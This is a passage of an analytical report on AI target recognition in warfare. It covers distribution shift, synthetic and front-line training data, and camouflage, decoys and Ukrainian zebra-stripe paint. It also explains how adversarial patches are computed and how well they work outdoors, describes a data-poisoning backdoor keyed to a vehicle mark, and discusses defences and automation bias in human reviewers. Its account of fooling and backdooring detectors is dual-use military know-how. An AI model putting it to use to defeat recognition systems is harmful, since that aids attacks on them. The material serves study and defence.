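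In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026), Siahkali, Verma and Gupta use unlabelled images from the new conditions to adjust the cut-off. The adjusted lists included the true class more often than the unadjusted ones, but were longer. "T-72, T-80" may be enough for a commander, while "T-72, tractor, bus" is a reason not to fire. No list can include a vehicle type that was absent from training. For known types, the dependable remedy is to collect new labelled images in each place and recalculate the cut-off, which takes time and people who can identify the vehicles.

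### Synthetic training images

Artificial images could fill gaps in an image library before a war starts, because engineers can render a computer model of a vehicle from any angle. Detectors trained only on these images often do badly on real ones. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes this to differences in object appearance, environment, sensor, background and scene layout.

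Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, measured the benefit for 15 types of military vehicle. They trained a detector on eight or 24 real photographs per type and added two kinds of artificial image. Simulated images came from three-dimensional models of the vehicles. Generated images came from FLUX, a program that makes pictures from text, after further training on the same few photographs. In a variant, outlines from the three-dimensional models guided FLUX. The table gives mean average precision on real photographs:

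| Training images | 8 real per type | 24 real per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9% | 83.1% |
| Real and generated | 70.9% | 85.9% |
| Real and generated with outlines | 76.0% | 88.2% |
| Real and simulated | 77.8% | 87.9% |
| Real, simulated and generated with outlines | 82.7% | 89.3% |

Training on simulated images alone gave 26.6 per cent. With all the artificial images added, eight real photographs per type worked almost as well as 24 without them. The researchers also used ten more real photographs per type to choose the best version of each detector, so the eight-photograph detectors needed 18 per type in total.

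This experiment shows that artificial images can make up for a shortage of real ones. But the training and test photographs came from the same collection and mostly show vehicles close up, so it did not test whether artificial images prepare a detector for changed conditions. Fokkinga and colleagues warn that flaws in how the outline-guided vehicles blend into their backgrounds could matter more for small or distant targets. FLUX without outlines tended to draw vehicles from the front even when the prompt specified another view, so it would be a poor way to fill a gap in viewing angles.

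How simulated radar images are processed can matter as much as how many there are. When Rainey and colleagues trained networks on simulated images without added noise, accuracy on real images was between 11 and 26 per cent. With the best amount of noise, it was between 73 and 92 per cent. They found that amount by testing on real images, which a force would not have for a vehicle it has never recorded.

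Synthetic training images also have mixed effects. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) reports that adding synthetic birds as drone look-alikes helped some detectors find drones but could also create a mismatch between the training data and real scenes. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites two comparisons in which models trained on generated images did worse than models trained on real ones, and recommends great caution.

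### Retraining from the front

Ukraine, by contrast, has abundant footage. According to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, Ukrainian drones record many terabytes of footage a day, and the defence ministry has millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. In 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a platform on which companies and allies can train models on this material without direct access to sensitive information. The collection is constantly updated, so it can reflect changes in the landscape and Russian equipment.

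CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* treats such updates as necessary to keep recognition models accurate. It also reports that drones' target recognition range has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in the best conditions. However, range does not measure error, and better cameras could account for part of the gain. The rise from 60 to 80 per cent in the 2017 Maven trial is a better, though rough, guide to what retraining alone can do.

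Labelling is the slow step. A developer of drones for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that properly labelled and cleaned data is scarcer than footage, and that its quality matters far more than the quality of the model. Another said that night thermal tracking and daylight tracking need separate training and evaluation. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that people still have to modify and retrain drone models for new or complex environments.

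Letting the model label its own footage would be faster but can entrench its errors. Engineers typically keep the highest-scoring labels and train on those, so a tractor that the model confidently labels a tank becomes a training example of a tank. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that if calibration has failed in the new conditions, some of the confident labels are wrong and retraining on them multiplies the false alarms, while correct labels with low scores are thrown away.

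Some methods adjust the model continuously while it is in use. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, tested four of them on degraded photographs that included unknown classes. The methods had difficulty classifying known objects accurately while also rejecting unknown ones, and some unknown objects still affected the updates.

Each update also produces a model whose errors nobody has measured. The engineers need labelled images from current conditions, kept out of the training set, to set a new threshold and recheck calibration. A unit that updates its software every week therefore needs new test images every week, labelled by the same people who are already short of time to label the training images.

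An opponent can change conditions faster than a classifier can be retrained. After Russian forces painted vivid stripes on their vehicles, Todd Humphreys of the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory estimated in *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (June 2026) that a classifier would need retraining on thousands of images of the new pattern. He expected any one paint scheme to work only briefly, but repainting a lorry takes far less effort than taking and labelling thousands of photographs.

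## Camouflage, decoys and adversarial patterns

An opponent can deliberately cause a recognition model to make errors by painting stripes on lorries, using camouflage or decoys, applying computed patterns, or tampering with training data. Only some of these methods would also fool a human reviewer.

### Who is fooled

Camouflage makes an object blend into its surroundings. A net over a tank breaks up its outline and lowers its contrast, which makes the tank harder for both people and software to find. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) cites earlier work that used standard detectors in place of human observers to judge camouflage, although the detectors and human observers disagreed at close range.

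A decoy imitates a target, so it causes false alarms, whereas camouflage causes misses. A human reviewer can check a false alarm, so a decoy has to look real to a person as well as to the machine.

An adversarial pattern is a surface pattern computed to make a recognition model fail. On a car's roof, it usually looks to a person like a garish poster, and the car is still easy to recognize. But human review may not correct the model's error, because nothing alerts the reviewer to a car that the model has missed.

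Data poisoning alters the training images or their labels so that the model learns a fault. In one form, called a backdoor, the model works normally except when a tank carries a particular mark, which causes the model to classify it as a lorry. A human reviewer would still recognise the tank, but ordinary test images wouldn't reveal the fault because none of them contains the mark. Footage from the front poses a similar but milder risk, since the opponent partly controls what drones film. If decoys fool hurried labellers into marking them as tanks, the next model trained on those labels will learn to detect decoys as tanks.

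Stripes on a lorry don't fit any of these descriptions well. They make it more conspicuous, and there is no sign that anyone computed them to fool a particular model. They work, if at all, by making the lorry look unlike the training images, which is a deliberate distribution shift.

### How a computed pattern lowers the score

Training uses calculus to work out how to change a network's weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of images. An attacker uses the same calculus to work out how to change an image's pixels to lower the detection score, while keeping the network fixed.

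Many tiny pixel changes can have a large combined effect on a model's output. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Changing every pixel by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction lowers the total, reduces it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. A total of 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82, would drop to −0.5, or a probability of 0.38. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.02. A model can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail on a computed pattern. Real networks are more complicated, but they behave roughly like this for small changes. A printed pattern covers only part of a vehicle, but it can change those pixels a lot.

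Someone who can edit an image file has to fool the model on that one image. A pattern on a real vehicle has to work for a camera whose position the attacker doesn't know. The standard objective is therefore an average:

choose the pattern P that minimises the average, over conditions t, of s(P, t)

Here s is the model's detection score for the vehicle, and t is a combination of viewpoint, distance and lighting. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) credits it with making patterns robust to changing physical conditions. Studies of printed patterns usually add penalties for colours that a printer can't reproduce and for abrupt changes of colour.

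An adversarial decal designed to work across many vehicles and views has to compromise between them. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured how much less effective this makes the decal. The study used rendered overhead images of vehicles and SegFormer-B0, a segmentation model that marks the pixels belonging to a vehicle. When a separate printable decal was computed for each of 24 images, the model failed on every one. A single decal meant for all vehicles and views succeeded on 42 per cent of the same images. The separate decals also made the model lose 26 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal, compared with 3 per cent for the shared one. Most of the shared decal's effect was therefore in the area it covered, where hiding the vehicle would have some effect anyway.

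### Colour, distance and unknown models

Printers can't reproduce every colour that a screen can show. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found the printed ones about 46 per cent less vivid on average. A pattern restricted to those printed colours was stronger than an unrestricted one against three of six segmentation models and weaker against two of four detectors. An attacker who designs a pattern for the printer's colours may therefore lose little effectiveness.

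Adversarial camouflage could become less effective if its colours later change. The pattern in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* resembles ordinary military camouflage, with angular patches in a fixed set of colours. Replacing those colours with another set largely cancelled its effect, even with the same shapes. Mud, fading and evening light also change colours, but the study was purely digital and did not test them.

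Distance removes fine detail. In the overhead images, one pixel covered about 5.6 cm, so a decal two metres wide was 36 pixels across. Any texture finer than a pixel blurred into its surroundings before the image reached the model.

The attacker may also not know which model the opponent uses. A pattern computed against one model sometimes works on another, which researchers call transfer, but the results are erratic. Shrestha and colleagues computed their decals against SegFormer-B0 and a detector called RetinaNet. One decal made SegFormer-B0 fail on 13 per cent of the vehicles it had found without the decal. The failure rate was 77 per cent for DeepLabv3, which had not been used to compute the decals, and 2 per cent for SegFormer-B2, a larger version of SegFormer-B0.

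These rates have to be compared with a control, because any object on a roof hides part of the vehicle. With an ordinary, uncomputed decal of the same size, DeepLabv3 still failed on 17 per cent of vehicles. None of the four detectors did more than 2.6 percentage points worse with a computed decal than with the ordinary one, including RetinaNet, which the attack had targeted directly. The choice of control also matters. SegFormer-B0 failed on 0.1 per cent of vehicles with the ordinary decal but on 8.2 per cent with a plain grey square, so the square alone can produce most of its 13 per cent failure rate.

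Transfer to other detectors looks stronger in some other digital tests. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, the researchers replaced the clothes of computer-generated people with their pattern and compared it with random arrangements of the same colours. The known detector's average precision fell from 70 to 26 per cent with the most effective colours. Across versions 9 to 12 of the same detector family, YOLO, the drop averaged about 37 points and ranged from 18 to 51. Detectors from one family share much of their design and training data, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer. When the researchers pasted their patterns onto ordinary photographs as a patch, instead of covering all the clothing, precision dropped by only 2 to 6 points.

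*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) also tested its patterns on detectors that were not used to compute them, and reports that average precision on vehicles fell by at least 47.1 per cent.

### What happens to printed patterns outdoors

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports the most informative outdoor experiment. The researchers printed patterns and put them on the roofs of real cars or on the ground around them. They filmed a side street from a tenth-floor balcony about 40 metres up and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They had full access to the detector, YOLOv3, and computed a separate pattern for each scene from images of that scene.

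They measured how far the pattern lowered the detector's score for the car. The digital figures are averages, and the outdoor ranges cover different cars, lighting and motion:

| Pattern and scene | Random pattern, digital | Computed pattern, digital | Computed pattern, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, side street | 29% | 71% | 66–80% |
| Around the car, side street | 22% | 81% | 25–57% |
| Roof, car park | 51% | 88% | 25–79% |

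(The paper's text gives 85 per cent as the largest outdoor reduction, but its table supports only 80.)

On the side street, the roof pattern worked about as well outdoors as in digital tests. The pattern of strips on the ground around the car was more effective than the roof pattern digitally but less effective outdoors. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) suggests that a roof pattern moves with the car and stays visible, while small errors in placing the strips change how they line up with the car.

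The car park result is weaker than it looks because Du and colleagues did not film cars with random patterns. The three outdoor reductions average 51 per cent, the same as for a random pattern in the digital test. Without an outdoor comparison, the effect of computing the pattern cannot be separated from the effect of covering the roof.

A lower score causes a miss only if it falls below the system's detection threshold. One car scored about 0.91 without a pattern and 0.29 with strips around it, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it but one with a threshold of 0.25 would still report it. A 25 per cent reduction would leave a car that had scored 0.9 at about 0.68, above both thresholds.

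Woo and Lee ran new digital tests with the same two placements, but their outdoor table repeats the values of Du and colleagues, whom it cites, with identical frame counts, so the table should not count as a second field trial. In their digital tests, mean average precision was 56 per cent without a pattern, 20 with a random pattern on the roof and 6 with a computed one. They attribute the loss mainly to the computed patterns, yet on the roof a random pattern alone accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost. They also conclude, as Du and colleagues did, that simulating weather while computing the pattern does not help. The score reductions support this, but the detector's precision was lower with simulated weather for every placement, so the conclusion depends on the measure.

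Other researchers use scale models, which are cheaper and need no permission to fly. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) is typical. The researchers view the painted car in a driving simulator from all sides and from eight heights, then photograph printed versions on 1:24 scale cars. They compute the pattern against YOLOv3 and also test it on five other detectors. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* uses a projector instead of printing to cast the pattern onto model vehicles on a white board. The detectors' confidence fell, but projected light doesn't fade or collect dirt as paint does. A small model photographed up close fills as many pixels as a real car far away, so these tests reproduce the apparent size of a distant car, but they leave out haze and the vibration of a drone.

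Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on die-cast vehicles and recorded no successful attacks. From this they calculate that the true success rate is probably below 13.3 per cent, a limit that corresponds to about 21 attempts at 95 per cent confidence. Their simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent, so the test was too small to contradict it. They also cite Hartnett and colleagues, who tested printed patches on overhead detectors and concluded that the threat may be lower than earlier work suggested.

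### Patterns for thermal cameras and radar

Printed colours mostly don't show up in thermal images, and *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains that hot or cold materials can't directly reproduce the textures that visible-light attacks rely on. According to *AdvDyn* (2026), spreading heat also blurs the sharp edges that a computed pattern needs, and the temperatures drift over time. The paper instead proposes a surface that electronics can switch between emitting more and less heat radiation without changing its temperature. Work on clothing is more advanced, and *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* describes earlier insulating garments that fooled thermal detectors even when the wearer moved.

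Paint can affect both visible-light and thermal cameras, because colours warm up differently. *CDUPatch* (2025) used this to compute a single pattern against both visible and thermal detectors. When the pattern covered roughly 30 per cent of a real car, both detectors missed the car from several angles and distances. According to the study, the effect varies with physical conditions. The pattern would presumably work less well at night or under cloud, because it depends on how colours warm up.

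Most attacks on SAR recognition are digital. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) slightly warp the finished radar image, which an opponent could do only with access to that image. They report that the models' reliance on the background makes them easier to attack, so dataset bias in radar collections is also a security problem. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates a physical attack, in which metal reflectors add bright echoes around a vehicle, but did not test real reflectors in the field. More reflectors fooled the models more often but would take more work to set up and be easier to notice. In the best transfer result, reflectors placed to fool one network fooled another 76.9 per cent of the time, but the rate was much lower for several other pairs of networks. An analyst would find it harder to dismiss a few odd bright points in a radar image than a poster on a car roof in a photograph.

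### Stripes, tyres and inflatable tanks in Ukraine

Russian lorries with white stripes over their green paint appeared in late May 2026. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get Dazzle Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (2026) describes two patterns that cover most of the outside of Ural and KAMAZ lorries, including the tyres. At the time, Ukraine was using drones against Russian supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reposted France 24 report, quotes a Russian military blogger who called the paint an attempt to confuse the drones' guidance.

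Nobody has published a measurement of whether zebra-stripe camouflage works. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that patterns missing from the training images would certainly affect a detector. UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* cites Ukrainian analysts who call the paint practically pointless because navies developed such stripes to mislead optical rangefinders. These analysts speak for one side in the war, and their argument is weak because a pattern invented for one purpose can still confuse a classifier. A spokesman for Brave1, Ukraine's defence innovation initiative, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was continuously adapting but gave no details.

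How well the striped paint works depends on the quality of the drone's sensors and algorithms, whether the drone also has a thermal camera, and whether the paint reduces the lorry's heat signature, according to an expert in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). The Slovenian news report *Zebrasta kamuflaža* adds that an operator would probably notice the lorry even if the software did not. The UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (July 2026) notes that people still fly battlefield drones remotely. That makes the paint less useful for now, though a pilot who relies on software to pick out vehicles along a road could still overlook a striped one.

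Satellite images from 2023 show tyres on the wings of Russian bombers. A person can still recognise the planes in these images, but in 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that the tyres make them difficult for many computer vision models to recognise. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats her remark as confirmation of the tyres' purpose. Her testimony is informed, but she gave no error rates.

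Paint can also be meant to mislead people. In RUSI's *Russia is painting dark stripes on its warships*, the naval researcher Sidharth Kaushal describes how the stripes could deceive the operator of a naval drone.

Decoys are common on both sides. A *Forbes* report carried by Euromaidan Press describes a range from canvas over wooden frames to inflatable tanks that imitate heat and radar signatures. One maker told Forces News that his decoys can be ready in minutes and contain a heat source, though this is a seller's claim. A heater can help against a thermal camera, but radar responds to shape and material, so the article is wrong to say that the heat makes the decoy look right on radar.

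Some decoys have fooled people. In January 2026 a drone from Rubicon, an elite Russian unit, hit what looked like an F-16 fighter at an air base in central Ukraine, and some Russians celebrated. Trench Art's *There Are A Bunch Of Fake F-16s Sitting Around In Ukraine* (2026) identifies the target as a decoy, based on the drone's own video. Business Insider's *Inflatable tanks are being used on battlefields in Ukraine* describes another case, in which drone footage showed that a group of tanks in a forest were inflatables after one turned up away from the trees. Neither case shows whether a recognition model was running or, if so, how it classified the decoy. Published cases are also a poor sample, because a side that recognises a decoy and flies on has little reason to publish the video.

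### Defences

In adversarial training, engineers compute patterns that fool their own model and add the resulting images to the training set with the correct labels. This protects best against attacks that resemble those in the training set, so a new pattern may still get through. If engineers train the model to accept any strange surface so that it catches disguised lorries, it may also start flagging brightly painted civilian ones. De Cubber points out that a model trained on military buses should not extend its detections to school buses.

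Woo and Lee mention defences that find a suspicious patch and remove it before detection. They cite a comparison of such defences, which found that how accurately a defence locates the patch is a poor measure of whether the detector then finds the object.

A second sensor makes deception harder, but the benefit depends on how the system combines the two. If it reports only what both cameras detect, a cold wooden tank no longer causes a false alarm, but an opponent can hide a real tank by fooling just one camera. If it reports whatever either camera detects, hiding becomes harder but decoys become more effective. Neither camera detected the car in *CDUPatch*, so the system would have missed it under either rule. Combining models of different designs should also help, because patterns that fool one model vary so much in how well they fool others.

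Checking consistency over time involves the same kind of choice. Woo and Lee suggest this check, which they haven't tested, because a pattern that hides a car in single frames may still make the score jump oddly across a video. If a pattern left the car detectable in 20 per cent of frames, and the frames were independent, the earlier rule against flickering false alarms, at least three detections in five frames, would report the car only 6 per cent of the time. Reporting any object detected at least once in five frames would raise this to 67 per cent, but would also report the flickering false alarms. Watching for longer is more useful against decoys, because a tank that never moves and leaves no tracks is suspicious. The decoy maker in Forces News recommends moving decoys for this reason.

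### Why cheap decoys may matter more

Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues that decoys need only be "good enough" against cheap attack drones and weapons with automatic recognition, because even a capable opponent has limited processing power and has to work through jamming. Decoy builders don't need to know which network the opponent runs, since this approach doesn't depend on a flaw in a particular model. Retraining the network won't help much if the decoy also looks like a tank to people.

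In the earlier example with 10,000 vehicles, the model flagged 45 real tanks and 199 other vehicles. A careful reviewer could dismiss most of the 199, because a person can tell a van from a tank in a photograph. If there were also 50 decoys that neither the model nor the reviewer could tell from tanks, the model would flag 45 of those as well. Even if the reviewer removed every other false alarm, half of the approved targets would be fake.

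One traditional reason for using decoys is to make an attacker waste expensive weapons, but this matters less when the weapons are cheap. RFE/RL gives a reported price of 6,000 dollars for the Hornet, one of the drones that Ukraine uses against lorries, which is far less than a large missile costs. A decoy that attracts a drone still uses up a flight and an operator's time, and it may reveal where the drone came from. But an elaborate inflatable that costs more than the drone is worth using only if it saves a real vehicle.

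Computed patterns could become more important as fewer people watch the raw video, because they make detectors miss targets and no reviewer checks the misses. A pattern that works also costs almost nothing to copy. So far, though, the best outdoor results come from tests on a few cars, against a detector that the researchers knew completely. The evidence for decoys is anecdotal, but it comes from a war in which neither side shared its model with the other. On that evidence, a commander with a small budget would do better to spend it on canvas and timber decoys than on computed patterns.

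## What automation bias is, and what it is not

Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its reliability warrants. It usually leads to one of two errors, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita explain in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024). In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, as when a reviewer approves a box that a model has drawn around a tractor and labelled a tank. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a reviewer overlooks a tank in plain view because the model drew no box around it.

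### When following a wrong label is not bias

Suppose a model's tank labels are right 95 per cent of the time, and a reviewer accepts one that turns out to be wrong. That mistake alone does not show automation bias. A reviewer who has no information beyond the labels should accept them all, and will be wrong one time in 20.

Even a reviewer who disagrees with the model may be right to accept its label. The label gives odds of 19 to 1 that the vehicle is a tank. Suppose the reviewer thinks it looks like a bus, and such impressions are right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the model. The impression counts 4 to 1 against a tank, so the combined odds are 19 to 4, a probability of 83 per cent. If the reviewer instead sees a row of passenger windows, which is 50 times as likely on a bus as on a tank, the odds of a tank fall to 19 to 50, a probability of 28 per cent, and accepting the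 label would be automation bias.

A reviewer who skips a worthwhile check also relies too much on the model. If checking never leads the reviewer to reject a correct label, it is worthwhile when

q × d × L > c

where q is the probability that the label is wrong, d is the chance that the check reveals this, L is the cost of acting on the wrong label and c is the cost of checking. With q at 5 per cent and d at 60 per cent, a check pays off if the error would cost more than about 33 times as much as the check. That is almost certainly true before a strike. Skipping the check is then a mistake even if the label happens to be right. But if a commander allows only a few seconds per image, the reviewer may have no chance to check, and the fault lies with the schedule.

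The 95 per cent figure must also hold for the place where the model is used and the question the reviewer is asking. In the earlier search for 50 tanks among 10,000 vehicles, a reviewer who took the model's 98 per cent accuracy as the chance that a flagged vehicle was a tank would rely on the model far too much. A strike may also require a higher probability than accepting a label does.

To show automation bias in a group, researchers need to know how often the same or similar people would have made the error without the machine. Lyell and Coiera's (2017) review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that few studies reported whether the effect was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

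### Complacency, deference and aversion

Complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine or of the task it performs. An analyst who no longer searches the raw image for vehicles the model may have missed is complacent, even if it missed none. An analyst who studies a boxed vehicle, notices its passenger windows and still approves the tank label shows automation bias without complacency. The two faults overlap because people who have stopped looking will miss whatever the machine misses. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experiments, notes that researchers disagree about whether to separate the two terms, and uses them interchangeably. The distinction still matters for training, since telling people to look more carefully won't help those who look and then discount what they see.

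People also defer to human advisers. If an analyst would have accepted the same wrong label from a colleague, the cause is deference to advice in general rather than to machines in particular. Researchers can test for this by giving people identical advice and telling some that it came from a human and others that it came from a machine.

People can also accept advice because it matches what they already believe, which is confirmation bias. Romeo and Conti discuss three studies that found this instead of automation bias. In one, participants were more inclined to end the contracts of low-scoring teachers with Moroccan-sounding names than those of teachers with Dutch names and similar scores. An analyst who expects an armoured column might likewise accept a doubtful tank label but question a doubtful bus label. Romeo and Conti do not think these studies refute automation bias, because the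 studies do not explain why people follow wrong advice from systems they say they distrust.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. People reject automated advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgement. They can be averse to a system in one situation and rely on it too much in another, so asking them whether they trust it is a poor way to predict what they will do.

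### The early experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the founding experiments on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

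Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. All but one of the students with the aid followed at least one wrong instruction, and as a group they followed 65 per cent of them, although the correct information was on the same screen.

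Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about six on the other 12. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, found the same pattern in medicine. Most studies there show that decision software improves performance overall, but they often overlook the new errors it can introduce. An overall gain does not justify using a system if its new errors do more harm than the errors it prevents.

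Students with the aid did not follow the target with the joystick any better than the others, and they found the experiment just as difficult. The aid therefore does not seem to have freed their attention for the joystick task, which would have made relying on it more reasonable. On average, they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it gave correct instructions 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. An exaggerated belief in its accuracy is therefore unlikely to explain most of their errors.

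The participants were students with little training and nothing at stake, but professional pilots made similar errors in a simulator. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators they could check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

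Skitka also found, in an experiment with 144 students, that pairs did no better than people working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect, and telling students that they must check the aid did not significantly reduce their errors. Teaching them about both types of error lowered the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

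Mary Dzindolet and colleagues studied a task closer to target recognition. Students looked at photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and decided whether each contained a camouflaged soldier, with advice from an automated detector. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002) reports three experiments with nearly 275 students, who tended to rely on their own judgement. They expected more of an automated aid than of a human one but were more likely to neglect its advice. *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003) reports that students trusted the detector at first, but distrusted even a reliable one after seeing it make errors.

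These results look like the opposite of Skitka's, though both sets of students misjudged how far to rely on a machine. One likely reason for the difference is that Dzindolet's students saw the detector's errors, while students in Skitka's experiment who did not look at the gauges could not know that the aid had failed.

In Yeh and Wickens's *Display Signaling in Augmented Reality* (2001), people searched simulated terrain for camouflaged targets, with display cues pointing to some of them. The cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were weaker when the cues were less reliable. A box on a drone image could have the same effects, so even a correct box can contribute to an omission if there is an unmarked launcher in the same image.

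### Why people stop checking

One explanation is that people avoid effort when a machine offers an answer. Skitka tested this by asking 70 students to imagine an aircraft whose computer and gauges disagreed about which engine had failed. The students read how reliable each source was, so comparing them took almost no work. They generally chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the students in the flight experiments followed wrong instructions because they had not checked the gauges, not because they had read and discounted them. This conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because the imaginary flight also differed from the experiments in having no joystick task and no time pressure.

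Research on prescribing software supports the same explanation. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people checked the safety of prescriptions less when they had the software's help. When the software was wrong, less checking was associated with more prescribing errors.

Attention is a separate cause, because even someone who makes an effort can concentrate only on the marked part of an image. Romeo and Conti describe a visual search study in which people found it harder to notice a target that the AI had missed than to notice a false alarm.

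People may also feel less responsible when they share a task with a machine. In Skitka's flight experiment, students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But they answered the question after the flights, so this may have been how they explained their behaviour rather than its cause. In a later study of hiring decisions, which Romeo and Conti review, emphasising participants' responsibility did not make them check more. Merely requiring a reviewer to sign for each target may therefore do little to prevent automation bias.

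Skitka's report is inconsistent about trust. Its text links a higher opinion of the aid's reliability with fewer errors, but its table of correlations links it with more. The table is more plausible, since students who expected wrong instructions had more reason to check them.

The effect of workload depends on what makes the work hard. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically diagnosis, if the machine's answer was hard to verify. They link the bias to the mental effort a decision requires, not specifically to multitasking. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both types of error, but neither more complex tasks nor interruptions made them more common. But Romeo and Conti describe a study in which people followed AI suggestions more closely when they had less time for the final decision. Participants resisted the suggestions better in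 a spatial reasoning task than when estimating a count.

When a reviewer cannot check a label, as may happen with radar images, accepting it may not be automation bias, because the reviewer has no better evidence. But the reviewer's approval then adds no protection against a wrong label.

Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because it encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. If a box has drawn an analyst's eyes away from a launcher, a warning not to trust the software too much may not help.

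### Why steady accuracy can make failures harder to catch

Lyell and Coiera reviewed evidence that people can make more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993) by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants did several flight tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Those with constant reliability noticed about a third of the system's failures, compared with about four-fifths for those with varying reliability.

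The usual explanation is that people learn how often a machine needs watching. Checking a system that almost never fails rarely reveals an error, so they check less. They then see fewer of its failures, which can make it seem more reliable than it is. People have a reason to keep checking a system whose performance regularly drops.

A more accurate model can still lead to fewer wrong decisions, even if the reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 labels wrong and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors, which leaves 40. A better model gets only 50 wrong, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches a third of them, which leaves about 33. If the reviewer caught less than 20 per cent of the better model's errors, more than 40 would remain. These figures are invented, but they show why a unit needs to measure how many errors get past the reviewer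 as well as how often the model is wrong.

A change in conditions could be especially dangerous for such a reviewer. A unit that moves to snow or a city after months of accurate labels on familiar ground may keep the checking habits it formed there. Errors would then rise before anyone had a reason to look more closely.

### Modern AI and explanations

Romeo and Conti reviewed experiments published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. About a third of the experiments concerned healthcare. Several found that experts are less susceptible to automation bias than novices but not immune. In one, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced readers' accuracy was 79.7 per cent when the suggestions were right and 19.8 per cent when they were wrong. For the most experienced, it was 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. These differences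 combine the harm from bad advice with the loss of help from good advice, and a comparison with no advice would isolate the harm.

The most common measure in the review is agreement with wrong AI advice. Like the single wrong label in the earlier example, it can count reasonable reliance as bias, as well as errors people would have made anyway. Romeo and Conti also selected studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, so the review can't show how often the bias occurs in ordinary work. Similar errors may occur with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which such a model misled physicians in their diagnoses.

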